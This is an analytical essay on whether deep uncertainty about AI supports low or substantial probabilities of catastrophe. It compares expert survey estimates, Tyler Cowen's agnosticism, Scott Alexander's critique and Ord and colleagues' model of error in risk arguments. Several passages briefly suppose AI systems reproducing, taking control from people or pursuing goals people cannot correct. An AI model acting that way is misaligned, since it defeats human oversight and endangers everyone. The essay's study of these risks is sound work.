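# Does Radical Uncertainty About AI Justify Low or Substantial Estimates of Catastrophe?

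## What a catastrophe estimate is, and what it means not to know

Nobody can confidently predict where artificial intelligence (AI) will lead. Some writers conclude from this that fear of a catastrophe is unwarranted, others that nobody can justifiably be confident of safety, and still others that no probability can be given at all.

### Catastrophe and credence

Here, "AI catastrophe" means human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, caused by AI. Other writers define catastrophe differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic if it reaches roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows for recovery, and existential if humanity could never regain its full potential. By these definitions, an AI catastrophe is an existential event, while the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, was a catastrophic one. Estimates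 therefore depend on the definition used. The probability that a tenth of humanity will die and the probability that humanity will permanently lose its power need separate estimates, and neither limits the other, since people could lose power without dying in large numbers.

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A credence of *p* corresponds to odds of (1 − *p*) to *p* against, so a 1% credence in catastrophe corresponds to odds of 99 to 1 against. Someone with that credence should expect a catastrophe as much as they would expect to draw the one black ball from an urn that also holds 99 white ones. They should also regard a bet that risks one dollar to win 99 as fair, but the urn is the better test because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out.

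Someone whose credence in catastrophe is one in a million must also have a credence of 999,999 in a million that it will not happen, which is a very confident belief about the future. A catastrophe within a century cannot be more likely than a catastrophe at any time. Small probabilities for short periods also add up, so a steady 1% per decade comes to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, over a century. If the catastrophe never comes, the person who said 1% and the person who said 20% can both claim to have been reasonable, because a single outcome does not settle whether either estimate was sound.

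Three more terms come up constantly, and buying a used car illustrates them. The prior is the credence held before considering the evidence under discussion, such as a buyer's credence that the car has a hidden fault before a mechanic inspects it. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a chosen set of past cases, such as the share of cars of that model and age that turned out to be faulty. The burden of proof is the rule for which side must produce evidence, and which side wins if neither does. The buyer might walk away unless the seller shows that the car is sound, or pay unless the mechanic finds a fault. A sensible buyer will usually take the base rate as the prior. A new manufacturer's first car has no such record, so the buyer has to find a prior another way or do without one.

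### Measurable risk and not knowing

The economist Frank Knight gave the standard account of the difference between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they cannot. A champagne producer knows roughly what share of the bottles will burst and can treat the breakage as an ordinary cost. A business cannot measure the chance that a new product will find buyers in the same way, and Knight traced profit and loss to decisions of that sort. He thought people could measure a chance by calculating it from the structure of the situation or by counting similar cases. When they could do neither, he thought, they still formed estimates, but these were judgements about a situation that had no real parallel.

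A die roll is the clearest example of a probability that can be calculated. A die has six faces and nothing favours any of them, so each gets a probability of one in six. This reasoning uses the principle of indifference, which is much less reliable elsewhere. A few thousand throws would reveal whether the die was loaded.

Estimates of the chance of an asteroid impact rest on craters, telescope surveys and well-tested physics rather than on this kind of symmetry. Asteroids about ten kilometres across, the size of the one that struck when the dinosaurs died out, hit the Earth roughly once in a hundred million years. The chance of such an impact in any given century is therefore about one in a million, and astronomers can improve on that figure by tracking individual asteroids.

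An AI system that surpasses people at nearly everything, including the design of its own successors, would be a new kind of mind. There are no past cases to count, and there is no accepted theory from which to work out what the system would do or how governments and companies would respond to it. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) discusses the process in which each AI system builds a better one, and argues that we lack even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. Even without agreed probabilities, he uses game theory to analyse how a party should decide whether to start the process when a rival faces the same choice.

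In a 1937 article defending his economic theory, John Maynard Keynes did not count roulette as uncertain, and he considered the weather only moderately so. But he saw no scientific basis for calculating any probability about the prospect of a European war or the price of copper twenty years ahead: "We simply do not know." Wars and copper prices both have long records, but data alone are not enough to calculate a probability if the conditions that generated them may not last. Keynes added that the need to act still compels people to behave as if they had done the calculation.

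Radical uncertainty means not knowing the possible outcomes, or how they come about, well enough to derive probabilities from data or accepted theory. It is different from a low probability. Astronomers, for example, know a great deal about large asteroid impacts and give one this century a tiny probability. It is also different from disagreement, since people can agree on a number without having good grounds for it. The definition leaves open whether someone this uncertain may still hold a credence. The philosopher Frank Ramsey argued in the 1920s that the bets a person would accept reveal their degrees of belief, which suggests that even a person with no data has a credence of some kind. A follower of Keynes can answer that such a number describes the person and gives no information about copper or AI.

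### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about AI catastrophe mix up three questions: which probability is right, whether any probability is right, and what to do. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems). Those researchers were giving an opinion about what to do, which doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is. One researcher might put the risk at 1% and still want a slowdown because the stakes are so large. Another might put it at 20% and oppose a slowdown because they think it would only let someone more careless take the lead. A researcher who refuses to name any number could take either side.

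The main subject here is belief, specifically which number, if any, is right. Questions about what to do come up only where an argument about belief depends on them.

### How far the estimates spread

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the most recent expert probabilities, from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It gives results for AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at prediction. The institute asked about an AI-caused disaster that kills more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. This is broader than AI catastrophe because it includes disasters from which humanity might recover, and narrower because it excludes a loss of power without mass death. Panel members answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to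 human workers; in the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks.

The survey usually cited for AI researchers is older. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, has run similar ones since 2016. Each respondent received one of three versions of the extinction question at random.

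Two smaller exercises show how much estimates depend on who answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises an earlier project in which 22 people who disagreed about the danger worked on it together. The concerned side was made up of domain experts, and the sceptical side was mainly superforecasters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers an audience at Harvard University that answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question.

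| Who answered | Outcome and date | Central estimate | Odds against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, slow progress | Over 10% of people killed, by 2030 | 0.08% | about 1,250 to 1 |
| Same experts, slow progress | Same, by 2100 | 2% | 49 to 1 |
| Same experts, rapid progress | Same, by 2030 | 1% | 99 to 1 |
| Same experts, rapid progress | Same, by 2100 | 10% | 9 to 1 |
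| Grace and colleagues, 1,321 researchers | Extinction or similar from AI advances, no date | 5% | 19 to 1 |
| Same survey, 661 researchers | Extinction or similar from inability to control AI, no date | 10% | 9 to 1 |
| Same survey, 655 researchers | Extinction or similar from AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 19 to 1 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, sceptical group | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | about 830 to 1 |
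| Same project, concerned group | Same | 20% | 4 to 1 |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Extinction or severe disempowerment | about 50% | even |

Individual estimates vary widely around the medians. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered the general question, the mean was 16.2%, three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Estimates from prominent individuals span an even wider range. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun at effectively zero.

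Individuals' estimates are also hard to compare because each comes with its own conditions. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, as McGreevy reported in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (2026). The notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) identify him as Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment, and add two more estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50%, with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who thinks regulation is likely could accept Williams's figure and still give a much lower overall estimate.

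Wording affects estimates even when the population surveyed and the subject stay the same. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it cannot be more probable than all the ways together. Yet the researchers asked about loss of control gave a median of 10%, against 5% for those asked the broader question. Each researcher saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. But random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much to begin with, and the same gap had appeared in 2022. The means were closer, at 19.4% for loss of control and 16.2% for the broader question. Respondents probably favoured round numbers, in which case a modest shift in opinion could move the median from one round number to the next.

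Research for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, found a larger effect among college graduates. Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when they saw examples of rare events beforehand, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". So "5%" may just be what people write when they mean "very unlikely". The survey's leader replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that someone with a minuscule number in mind would more naturally enter 0% or 1%, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher figures. This reply is reasonable for the AI researchers, but it does not show that their 5% is accurate to within a factor of two, or even ten.

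The time horizon affects some estimates much more than others. Adding "within the next 100 years" left the researchers' median at 5% and lowered the mean only to 14.4%, so either most of them expect nearly all the danger to fall within a century or they paid little attention to the added words. On the 2026 panel, the median expert's figure under slow progress rises from 0.08% by 2030 to 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100, a 25-fold increase. Quoted without their dates, the lowest and highest of these figures could be mistaken for rival expert opinions, even though they came from the same panel.

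Some critics think the surveys bias the answers. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions take an existential-risk perspective. Only 15% of the people invited took part, so worried researchers may also be overrepresented. AI Impacts points out that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else. This answers the charge that a committed minority produced the result, but it does less to answer Dietterich, because the wording of a question may have the most influence on people who have barely considered the subject.

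Closer agreement would not settle the matter either. Kauk asked 241 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, the general question. The middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, with a median of 10%. He warns that these are not independent judgements and probably reflect human writing, including published surveys. The models' answers vary far less than the researchers' do, but that is no reason to think they are more accurate.

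Grace and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their figures. Their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and their answers to another pair of questions were hard to reconcile. In aggregate, they forecast an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but an even chance for every occupation only by 2116. AI Impacts still defends collecting such guesses, arguing that any decision to rush or regulate a technology already relies on a guess about the future, usually an unstated one.

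## The view that an unknowable future gives no reason for alarm

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, made the best-known case for staying calm about a future nobody can foresee. He published it in March 2023 as *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-founded.

### From the printing press to "radical agnosticism"

Cowen writes that for nearly the whole lives of most Americans, their country has dominated much of the world and kept them fairly safe, and technology has not changed in any truly radical way. He thinks AI ends this technological stability, and that American dominance and the safety it provided are under strain. People who have known only this calm have little to guide them, so he distrusts almost all the reactions he sees, including the optimists'.

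He then compares AI with earlier changes of similar size. When printing began, nobody had any real idea what it would bring. It made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and he suggests it contributed to Europe's wars of religion. People could foresee just as little about fossil fuels and fire. He thinks they were still right to go ahead with printing and fire. If AI is a change of this kind, he argues, nobody can forecast its long-term or even medium-term effects, neither Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who expects AI to kill everyone, nor Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. His conclusion is "radical agnosticism", under which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely", including catastrophe, which he considers a distant possibility.

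This view offers a reason why the future of AI may be unknowable, even to experts. A scholar in 1450 could have known everything about metal type and still not have foreseen the Reformation, because the outcome depended on how preachers, princes and readers would use the press, which they did not yet know themselves. An expert on AI may be in the same position today. If so, it would be a mistake to answer a forecast of doom point by point, since the answer would need as much foresight as the forecast. Cowen declines to argue on the pessimists' terms for this reason.

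Critics questioned whether the future is this unpredictable. In Daily Nous' *Thinking about Life with AI*, the philosopher Justin Weinberg wrote that saying AI will be as unpredictable as fire or printing is itself a bold prediction. He thought past forecasts had a mixed record. Writers in 1950 who imagined the year 2000 foresaw something like video calls, but they still assumed that "the housewife of 2000" would do the cleaning. A reader replied that this assessment was generous, since the same forecast predicted that housewives would melt their dirty plastic dishes down the drain. Weinberg allowed that he might have been too kind.

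Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who shares much of Cowen's enthusiasm for economic growth, objected that people could have foreseen the broad outline. Someone watching the first humans master fire could have predicted that humans would come to dominate the Earth at the expense of other animals. He has a similarly broad worry about AI, that something much more capable than people would end up controlling the future, by whatever route. He has the benefit of hindsight, which makes it easy to pick out the broad predictions that came true and forget the equally broad ones that would have failed. But he is right that Cowen's examples count mainly against detailed forecasts.

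The same point exposes a gap in Cowen's reasoning. Any particular five-card poker hand has about a 1 in 2.6 million chance of being dealt, yet about half of all hands contain at least a pair. Catastrophe likewise covers many scenarios, and each can be very unlikely without their total probability being small. A thorough agnostic does not know that total, so cannot call it low or high. Scott Alexander, another blogger, made the best-known version of this complaint in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He gave the name "safe uncertainty fallacy" to concluding that things will be fine because we have no idea what will happen.

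Cowen also makes a separate argument, taking comfort from how well printing and fire turned out. If their success is evidence that great inventions do more good than harm, then people can learn something about AI from the past. That weakens his claim that the future is unknowable, and the more unknowable the future is, the less reassurance he can draw from past inventions.

### What Hayek and Popper add

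Cowen writes that at some point your "inner Hayekian (Popperian?)" has to pull you away from such worries. He does not explain the remark, but each name suggests a well-known argument.

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) that the knowledge an economy depends on exists only in pieces scattered among many people. A shipper knows about a half-empty vessel, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle. No planner could gather all of this knowledge, and much of it would be out of date by the time it arrived. Prices let people act on one another's knowledge without anyone having all of it. Someone who tries to work out the consequences of AI by reasoning alone is in the planner's position. Millions of engineers, firms and officials will respond to each new system using knowledge that person lacks, and some of them will fix problems that look insoluble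 to an outsider.

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends strongly on the growth of knowledge, and nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover later. Predicting a discovery in full would mean having already made it. The argument applies to AI in two ways, because the outcome depends both on how researchers build more capable systems and on whether they learn to control them.

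Both arguments give equally good reason to distrust confident stories that AI will end the world and confident stories that it will not. Hayek's scattered individuals include people who will misuse AI in ways no planner imagined, and Popper's argument implies that nobody can predict that researchers will find a method of control in time. Neither man ruled out all prediction. Hayek thought a theory of a complex system could predict the general pattern without the details, and Popper accepted predictions of the form "if this happens, that will follow". The claim that AI systems much more capable than people would take control from them has this conditional form. It may be false, but showing that would take an argument about AI specifically. Some of Popper's followers go further than he did and reject probabilities for such events altogether.

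### Why pessimism feels convincing

Cowen also tries to explain why thoughtful people argue themselves into fear. Destroying is easier than creating, and it is also easier to describe. Anyone who imagines the future from scratch has to work out how jobs, governments and armies would fit together in a world with powerful AI, and every attempt exposes another gap. The story in which everything ends, which Cowen sums up as "boom!", has no such gaps. He thinks that the longer people talk about the future this way, the more pessimistic they become and the more they believe they can predict it.

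Suppose Cowen is right about this. Evidence should change your credence in a danger only if how likely it is depends on whether the danger is real. If long argument would convince 80% of people whether or not the danger is real, then meeting someone it has convinced should leave your credence unchanged. If it would convince 80% when the danger is real and 60% when it is not, a credence of 10% should rise to about 13%. Your credence should fall only if argument would convince more people in a safe world than in a dangerous one, which Cowen does not suggest. His explanation of the arguers' conviction is a reason to give it little weight and return to the prior, but it does not make the prior low.

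The drift Cowen describes is not inevitable. The sceptical forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's joint project discussed the subject at length with the concerned forecasters and stayed sceptical. If AI researchers who have thought a lot about the danger are slightly more worried than the rest, Cowen's account would explain it, but it could also be that they learned something, or that worried people choose to think about the danger more. Habit can also bias people the other way. Cowen says that most people cannot truly imagine living through radical change, which may just as easily make them complacent.

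One part of Cowen's explanation is a reason for more worry if it is true. If destruction is easier than creation, a powerful AI system, or a person using one, needs less to go right to wreck a society than to improve it. Mowshowitz did not recognise his own reasoning in Cowen's account. He said he almost never heard anyone infer doom from the difficulty of picturing a good outcome.

### The aeroplane and the end of stasis

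Cowen anticipates the objection that no one would board a plane if they were radically uncertain whether it could land. He replies that there is no "ongoing stasis" to choose, because American dominance and slow technological change are both ending. People will face radical uncertainty whatever they do about AI, so he asks whether they get something in return. He thinks AI could bring cheap and plentiful intelligence, help against other existential risks and a somewhat longer period of American leadership. A country that held back might get the upheaval without the benefits, and might then have to deal with Chinese systems. He sees no prospect of an international agreement to stop.

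Mowshowitz agreed that stasis was over and that he had no hope of preventing the next generation of models. But he would not board the plane, even if he were 90% confident that it would land. If he and everyone else on Earth had to fly eventually, he would work on making air travel safer and want to build a different plane. An unavoidable journey still leaves open which plane to take and how soon to leave.

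The disagreement is mostly about what to do, and Cowen has a point there. Anyone deciding whether to slow AI down should compare the dangers of going ahead with the dangers of holding back, which include wars and pandemics that AI might have helped to prevent. Comparing rapid AI with perfect safety overstates the case for stopping. If the chance of ruin is 20% with rapid AI and 15% without it, avoiding rapid AI lowers the risk by five percentage points and gives up whatever benefits it would have brought.

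But the estimated chance of catastrophe with rapid AI is still 20%, and learning that the alternative is also dangerous does not lower it. Mowshowitz used a similar example, with figures he did not endorse. If building advanced AI quickly in America meant a 50% chance of death and leaving it to China meant 75%, America might have good reason to go first, but the chance of death would still be 50%.

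The claim that nobody can stop AI may even raise the estimate. The chance of a catastrophe from very powerful AI is the chance that someone builds it, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if they do. If those chances are 80% and 10%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. If it becomes certain that someone will build it, and nothing else changes, the chance of catastrophe rises to 10%.

### What probability Cowen has in mind

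Cowen never gives a number, and readers can take his conclusion in at least three ways. When he calls catastrophe "distant", he seems to mean that it is improbable. When he recommends agnosticism and declines to argue, he seems to be refusing to give a probability. But someone who gives no probabilities cannot call a scenario unlikely or expect, as Cowen does, that AI will do considerably more good than harm. In the closing pages he urges readers to "take the plunge", which reads as advice to proceed whatever the probability. The Free Press, an online publication, reprinted Cowen's essay (2023) in the week the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google, and the editor presented it in this last way in an introduction, as an argument that nobody can or will stop the technology.

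His other remarks from that period help to separate these readings. In *AGI risk and Austrian subjectivism* (2023), a Marginal Revolution post from the month before, he traced his scepticism partly to his training in Austrian economics, the school Hayek belonged to, which stresses people's subjective experience. He saw "zero evidence" that AI was on a path to consciousness, and said this was one reason he did not expect a super-powerful AI to wake up and decide to kill everyone. The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* excerpts an interview, given before OpenAI released GPT-4, in which he said the takeover scenario had never convinced him, because a language model does not think and could not act on the physical world in the way a takeover would require.

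These reasons for a low probability rest on claims about what AI is, not on ignorance of the future. They can also be challenged. A chess program beats its opponents without being conscious, so a system that isn't conscious might also pursue a harmful goal. The point about the physical world applied to the chatbots of the time, and it holds only as long as people do not connect such systems to tools and machines.

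A talk Cowen gave at the University of St Andrews in December 2022 fits best with the advice to proceed regardless. According to the transcript in New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI* (2023), he could see the case for stopping AI if someone had a magic wand that worked worldwide. Since nobody has one, he thought the choice was whether the United States or China would come first, and he wanted it to be the United States. He also doubted that alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, could remove the danger. He said that success in 97% of cases would be phenomenal, but that the remaining 3% could still reproduce and take over. This is hard to reconcile with a low estimate of catastrophe, because it implies that even a small failure rate could be fatal once AI systems are powerful enough to destroy everything.

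In the same talk he said he suspected that people who obsess over alignment had so far made AI riskier, by getting everyone to think about how it could do terrible things. In his essay three months later, he supported "constructive work" on alignment, of the kind that improves any technology, and said he had funded some through Emergent Ventures, his grant programme. In February he had compared his worry about alignment to worrying whether his car's brakes would work on a slippery road, and added that he would let an AI run a swarm of military drones but not nuclear weapons. So he takes unreliable AI seriously, and treats it as an engineering problem that people can reduce with practice.

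### What he has said since

*My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, May 2023) summarizes an interview in which Cowen argued that people worried about AI risk needed a more convincing case and were too willing to reduce freedom over a risk that was far from certain. He has also expressed the demand for a better case as a call for a published model.

A year later he declared the AI safety movement dead in a Bloomberg column, which also ran as The Irish Times' *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024). He returns to the printing press, arguing that its early users did not and could not solve its safety problems in advance, and that people dealt with them case by case. He recommends that we likewise build AI systems, let people use them, and improve them along the way. This approach works when the first serious failure leaves people able to learn from it. The two sides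 disagree about whether AI could fail in a way that does not, and the analogy cannot settle that question.

The column also cites as evidence that stock markets were reaching new highs, which Cowen would not expect if the end were near, and that leading scientists were not publishing models of an AI apocalypse. But if nobody can foresee the effects of AI, investors cannot either, and a bet on extinction would never pay them anyway, so high share prices are weak evidence against catastrophe. In September 2026, *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (Yglesias, 2026) answered a later version of the challenge, in which Cowen asked worriers for predictions that people could invest on. Yglesias replied that the worriers he knew mostly recommended buying AI shares. They expect AI to become enormously powerful and think this could lead to extinction, and the first belief matters far more to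 an investor. Rising share prices are therefore consistent with both their view and the optimists'.

Cowen has since become more willing to forecast. In The Long Game's podcast interview *AI With a Western Soul* (February 2026), he expected AI to change the world little within five years but a great deal within ten to fifteen, because large institutions adopt it slowly. He also gave a 10% chance that China would turn away from the technology, shortly after remarking that few people are good at predicting big events in China. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) describes a keynote in which he expected growth to rise from about 2% to 2.5%, without mass unemployment. These are the kind of medium-term predictions about a radical technology that his 2023 essay said nobody is good at making. He could reply that roughly guessing the pace of change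 is easier than forecasting where it leads. Still, if he can put 10% on a surprising decision by the Chinese government, he can hardly object in principle to putting a number on catastrophe.

Tyler Cowen has not changed his position on stopping AI. When a friend asked what could halt or significantly slow it, his answer in The Free Press in August 2026 was "Not much." His tone on other matters has been less settled. In a May 2026 review of Robert Wright's *The God Test*, a book about AI and awe, he was "somewhat worried" that the coming change in what people hold in awe would not go well (reproduced in New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen on Robert Wright's The God Test*, 2026).

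In July he signed "We Must Act Now", a statement on AI and the economy that had nearly 2,000 signatories within days, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026) quotes the statement's call for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer the technology. One of the statement's organisers, the economist Anton Korinek, told Lichtenberg (2026) that "we are driving in the fog", and he treats this uncertainty as a reason to prepare.

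John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, drew the opposite lesson on a Cato Institute podcast. He argued that because nobody knows what AI will do, governments cannot sensibly steer it and should wait and respond to problems as they appear, as they did with aircraft safety. Like Cowen in 2023, he pointed to many inventions that frightened people and turned out well. Both he and the statement discussed jobs and growth, where there is usually time to correct a mistaken policy, and neither gave a probability of extinction.

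## The view that ignorance rules out a confidently low number

In his reply to Cowen on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander objected to the safe uncertainty fallacy, the inference from ignorance to safety. He put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%, and said he would still call Cowen's reasoning bad even if AI never did anything wrong again. He wrote that people had long reasoned the same way about when advanced AI would arrive, assuming it was far off because nobody could name a date. GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month, already struck him as roughly the kind of AI they had expected decades later.

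### The starship

Alexander's counterexample is an alien starship, a hundred miles long, that astronomers spot on its way to Earth. Nobody would have any idea what was about to happen. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders who need uranium, or they might have died long ago and left the ship empty. Hardly anyone would infer from this ignorance that the ship was safe.

The starship example is persuasive partly because we would know that the ship's builders could travel between stars and could probably overpower us. A faint unexplained light in the night sky is also a mystery, but it doesn't worry people because such lights nearly always turn out to be aircraft, satellites or planets. Ignorance alone cannot make a danger small, but our alarm at the starship would come from what we know about it. Someone who regards AI as one more invention, and not as a newcomer that could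 overpower us, can therefore accept Alexander's logic and stay calm.

Alexander guessed that Cowen might mean that things almost never kill all of humanity, that extinction is only one of a great many possible outcomes, or that an unproven danger should be given a probability of zero. He rejected all three and asked for a number, since "distant possibility" could mean 1%, 5 to 10%, or even his own estimate of 33%. He thought that someone who is completely ignorant should say 50%, and that anyone who gives a higher or lower figure needs a specific argument for it.

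### What a tiny number commits you to

The 50% rule has problems, but Alexander's main claim, that a very low credence needs support like any other strong belief, does not depend on it. If you give a catastrophe one chance in a million, you should be able to make a million equally well-founded statements and be wrong about once. In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this test to his belief that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would not destroy the world. He admitted that he could not make a million equally secure statements and be wrong only once.

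Astronomers have the evidence to support their one-in-a-million estimate for a large asteroid impact this century. Someone who gives the same figure for an AI catastrophe, but also says that nobody can foresee what AI will do, is denying that anyone has the kind of knowledge that could justify it.

A lower estimate needs more support. The sceptical forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's joint project put existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, so only about one in 830 forecasts like theirs should be wrong. That standard is demanding, but people with good track records and relevant evidence might meet it. At 2%, one forecast in 50 should be wrong. Alexander's claim is therefore strongest against people who treat the danger as negligible, and much weaker against people who think it is merely unlikely.

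### When the calculation may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what happens when somebody does have a calculation behind a tiny number. They imagine a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The scientists who wrote it calculated that figure on the assumption that their own argument is sound, but a reader has to allow for the chance that it is not. If X is the catastrophe and A is "the argument is sound", then

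P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The reader has to estimate the chance that the argument is flawed, P(not A), and the chance of catastrophe if it is, P(X|not A).

Ord and his co-authors try one in a thousand for the chance that the report is wrong, and the same for the chance of catastrophe if it is. Multiplied together, these give one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, an error in the report would be a much more likely explanation than an accident as improbable as the report claimed.

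One in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess at how often scientific arguments fail. By one statistical estimate, journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1 or 2% of the time, even though lives depend on it.

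Ord and colleagues sort the possible errors into calculation, model and theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through an error of calculation, because one piece of software used imperial units where another required metric ones. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left an important reaction out of their model, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Lord Kelvin was working from an incomplete theory. He estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody in his day knew that radioactivity heats it from within.

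In general, an error is as likely to make a figure too high as too low, but when the report's figure is one in a billion, there is very little room below it and a great deal above. Alexander illustrated this in an earlier essay, *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010), with an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Anyone who finds a bug in the model should go back to what they believed before they saw the model, perhaps 50%. An argument that you trust 99% can therefore lower your estimate by a factor of a hundred at most, however small a probability it gives.

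Alexander also noted an exception. If a billion people enter a lottery, Bob's chance of winning is one in a billion, and doubts about how the lottery works do not raise it much. Even if the organisers rigged the draw, there is no more reason to think they rigged it for Bob than for anyone else. His chance was tiny before anyone made an argument, so it stays tiny if an argument fails.

### The Large Hadron Collider

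Ord and colleagues applied their formula to fears that the Large Hadron Collider might destroy the Earth. Critics worried that its collisions could make a black hole or a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that would convert everything it touched into more of the same. In the blog post *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, Ord cited the official figure for a strangelet disaster, about 1 in 50 million.

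The usual reassurance was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years, and the Moon and stars are still there. An influential study of an earlier American collider used this reasoning to put the strangelet risk below two in a billion per year. The study's argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, far larger than the study's estimate of the risk.

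That collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument for its safety. The argument had ignored the fact that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. Experts had missed a flaw in an argument about the safety of the whole planet, but fixing it gave no reason to think the danger was greater.

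Ord and colleagues asked how reliable the safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider would have to be. They supposed, for illustration, that people would accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of destroying the Earth through a flaw in the argument would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one argument in 10,000 of this quality contained a serious error, the chance of disaster given such an error would have to be below 0.15%. They said that because nobody knows what that chance is, it would be too bold to put it below 0.15% without a further argument. They concluded that the existing safety report should not be the final assessment of the collider's safety.

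Yudkowsky accepted the verbal argument that the physicists might be wrong and that nobody could be sure what would happen if they were, but he disliked attaching these numbers to it. A conference speaker had put the chance of an error at one in 1,000 or more, and the chance of disaster if there was one also at one in 1,000 or more. Yudkowsky thought neither figure had any basis. He also thought that no further physics paper could satisfy someone who argued this way, so people should openly debate whether to ban every experiment whose safety they cannot prove with certainty. In *Unknown unknowns*, Crease (2016) went further and wrote that people who invoke unknown dangers to get colliders closed do science a disservice.

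Ord and colleagues answer that a further paper reduces the chance of error if its argument does not depend on the first, because both arguments would have to fail. The physicists who studied black holes for the new collider had done something similar. They argued that any black holes would evaporate, and that if some were stable, our understanding of physics would have to be wrong in a further way for those from the collider to be dangerous when those from cosmic rays are not. They also argued that even stable black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If three independent arguments each had a one in 100 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million.

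Yudkowsky's complaint about the other number, the probability of disaster if the physics is wrong, is harder to answer because physics can't establish that number. That probability might be far below one in 1,000. The theories that led people to expect tiny black holes also predict that they evaporate, so if those theories are wrong, there is less reason to expect the black holes at all.

Ord and his co-authors also considered whether their reasoning would forbid every action, even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it will not end the world. They replied that nobody has a plausible account of how dropping a pencil could do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal. So doubt about an argument raises the estimate much more when there is a plausible way for the disaster to happen. People who worry about AI think they have a plausible account, in which systems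 more capable than people pursue goals that people cannot correct. People who find this account no more plausible than the pencil one will not find the formula persuasive.

### The same formula for safety and for doom

AI has no safety calculation as detailed as the physicists' one, so doubts about the argument should count for more. Suppose someone calculates that the chance of AI catastrophe is one in a million. You think there is a 5% chance that the calculation is flawed, and that if it is, the chance of catastrophe is 10%. Your credence should be

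0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.10 ≈ 0.005, or about 0.5%.

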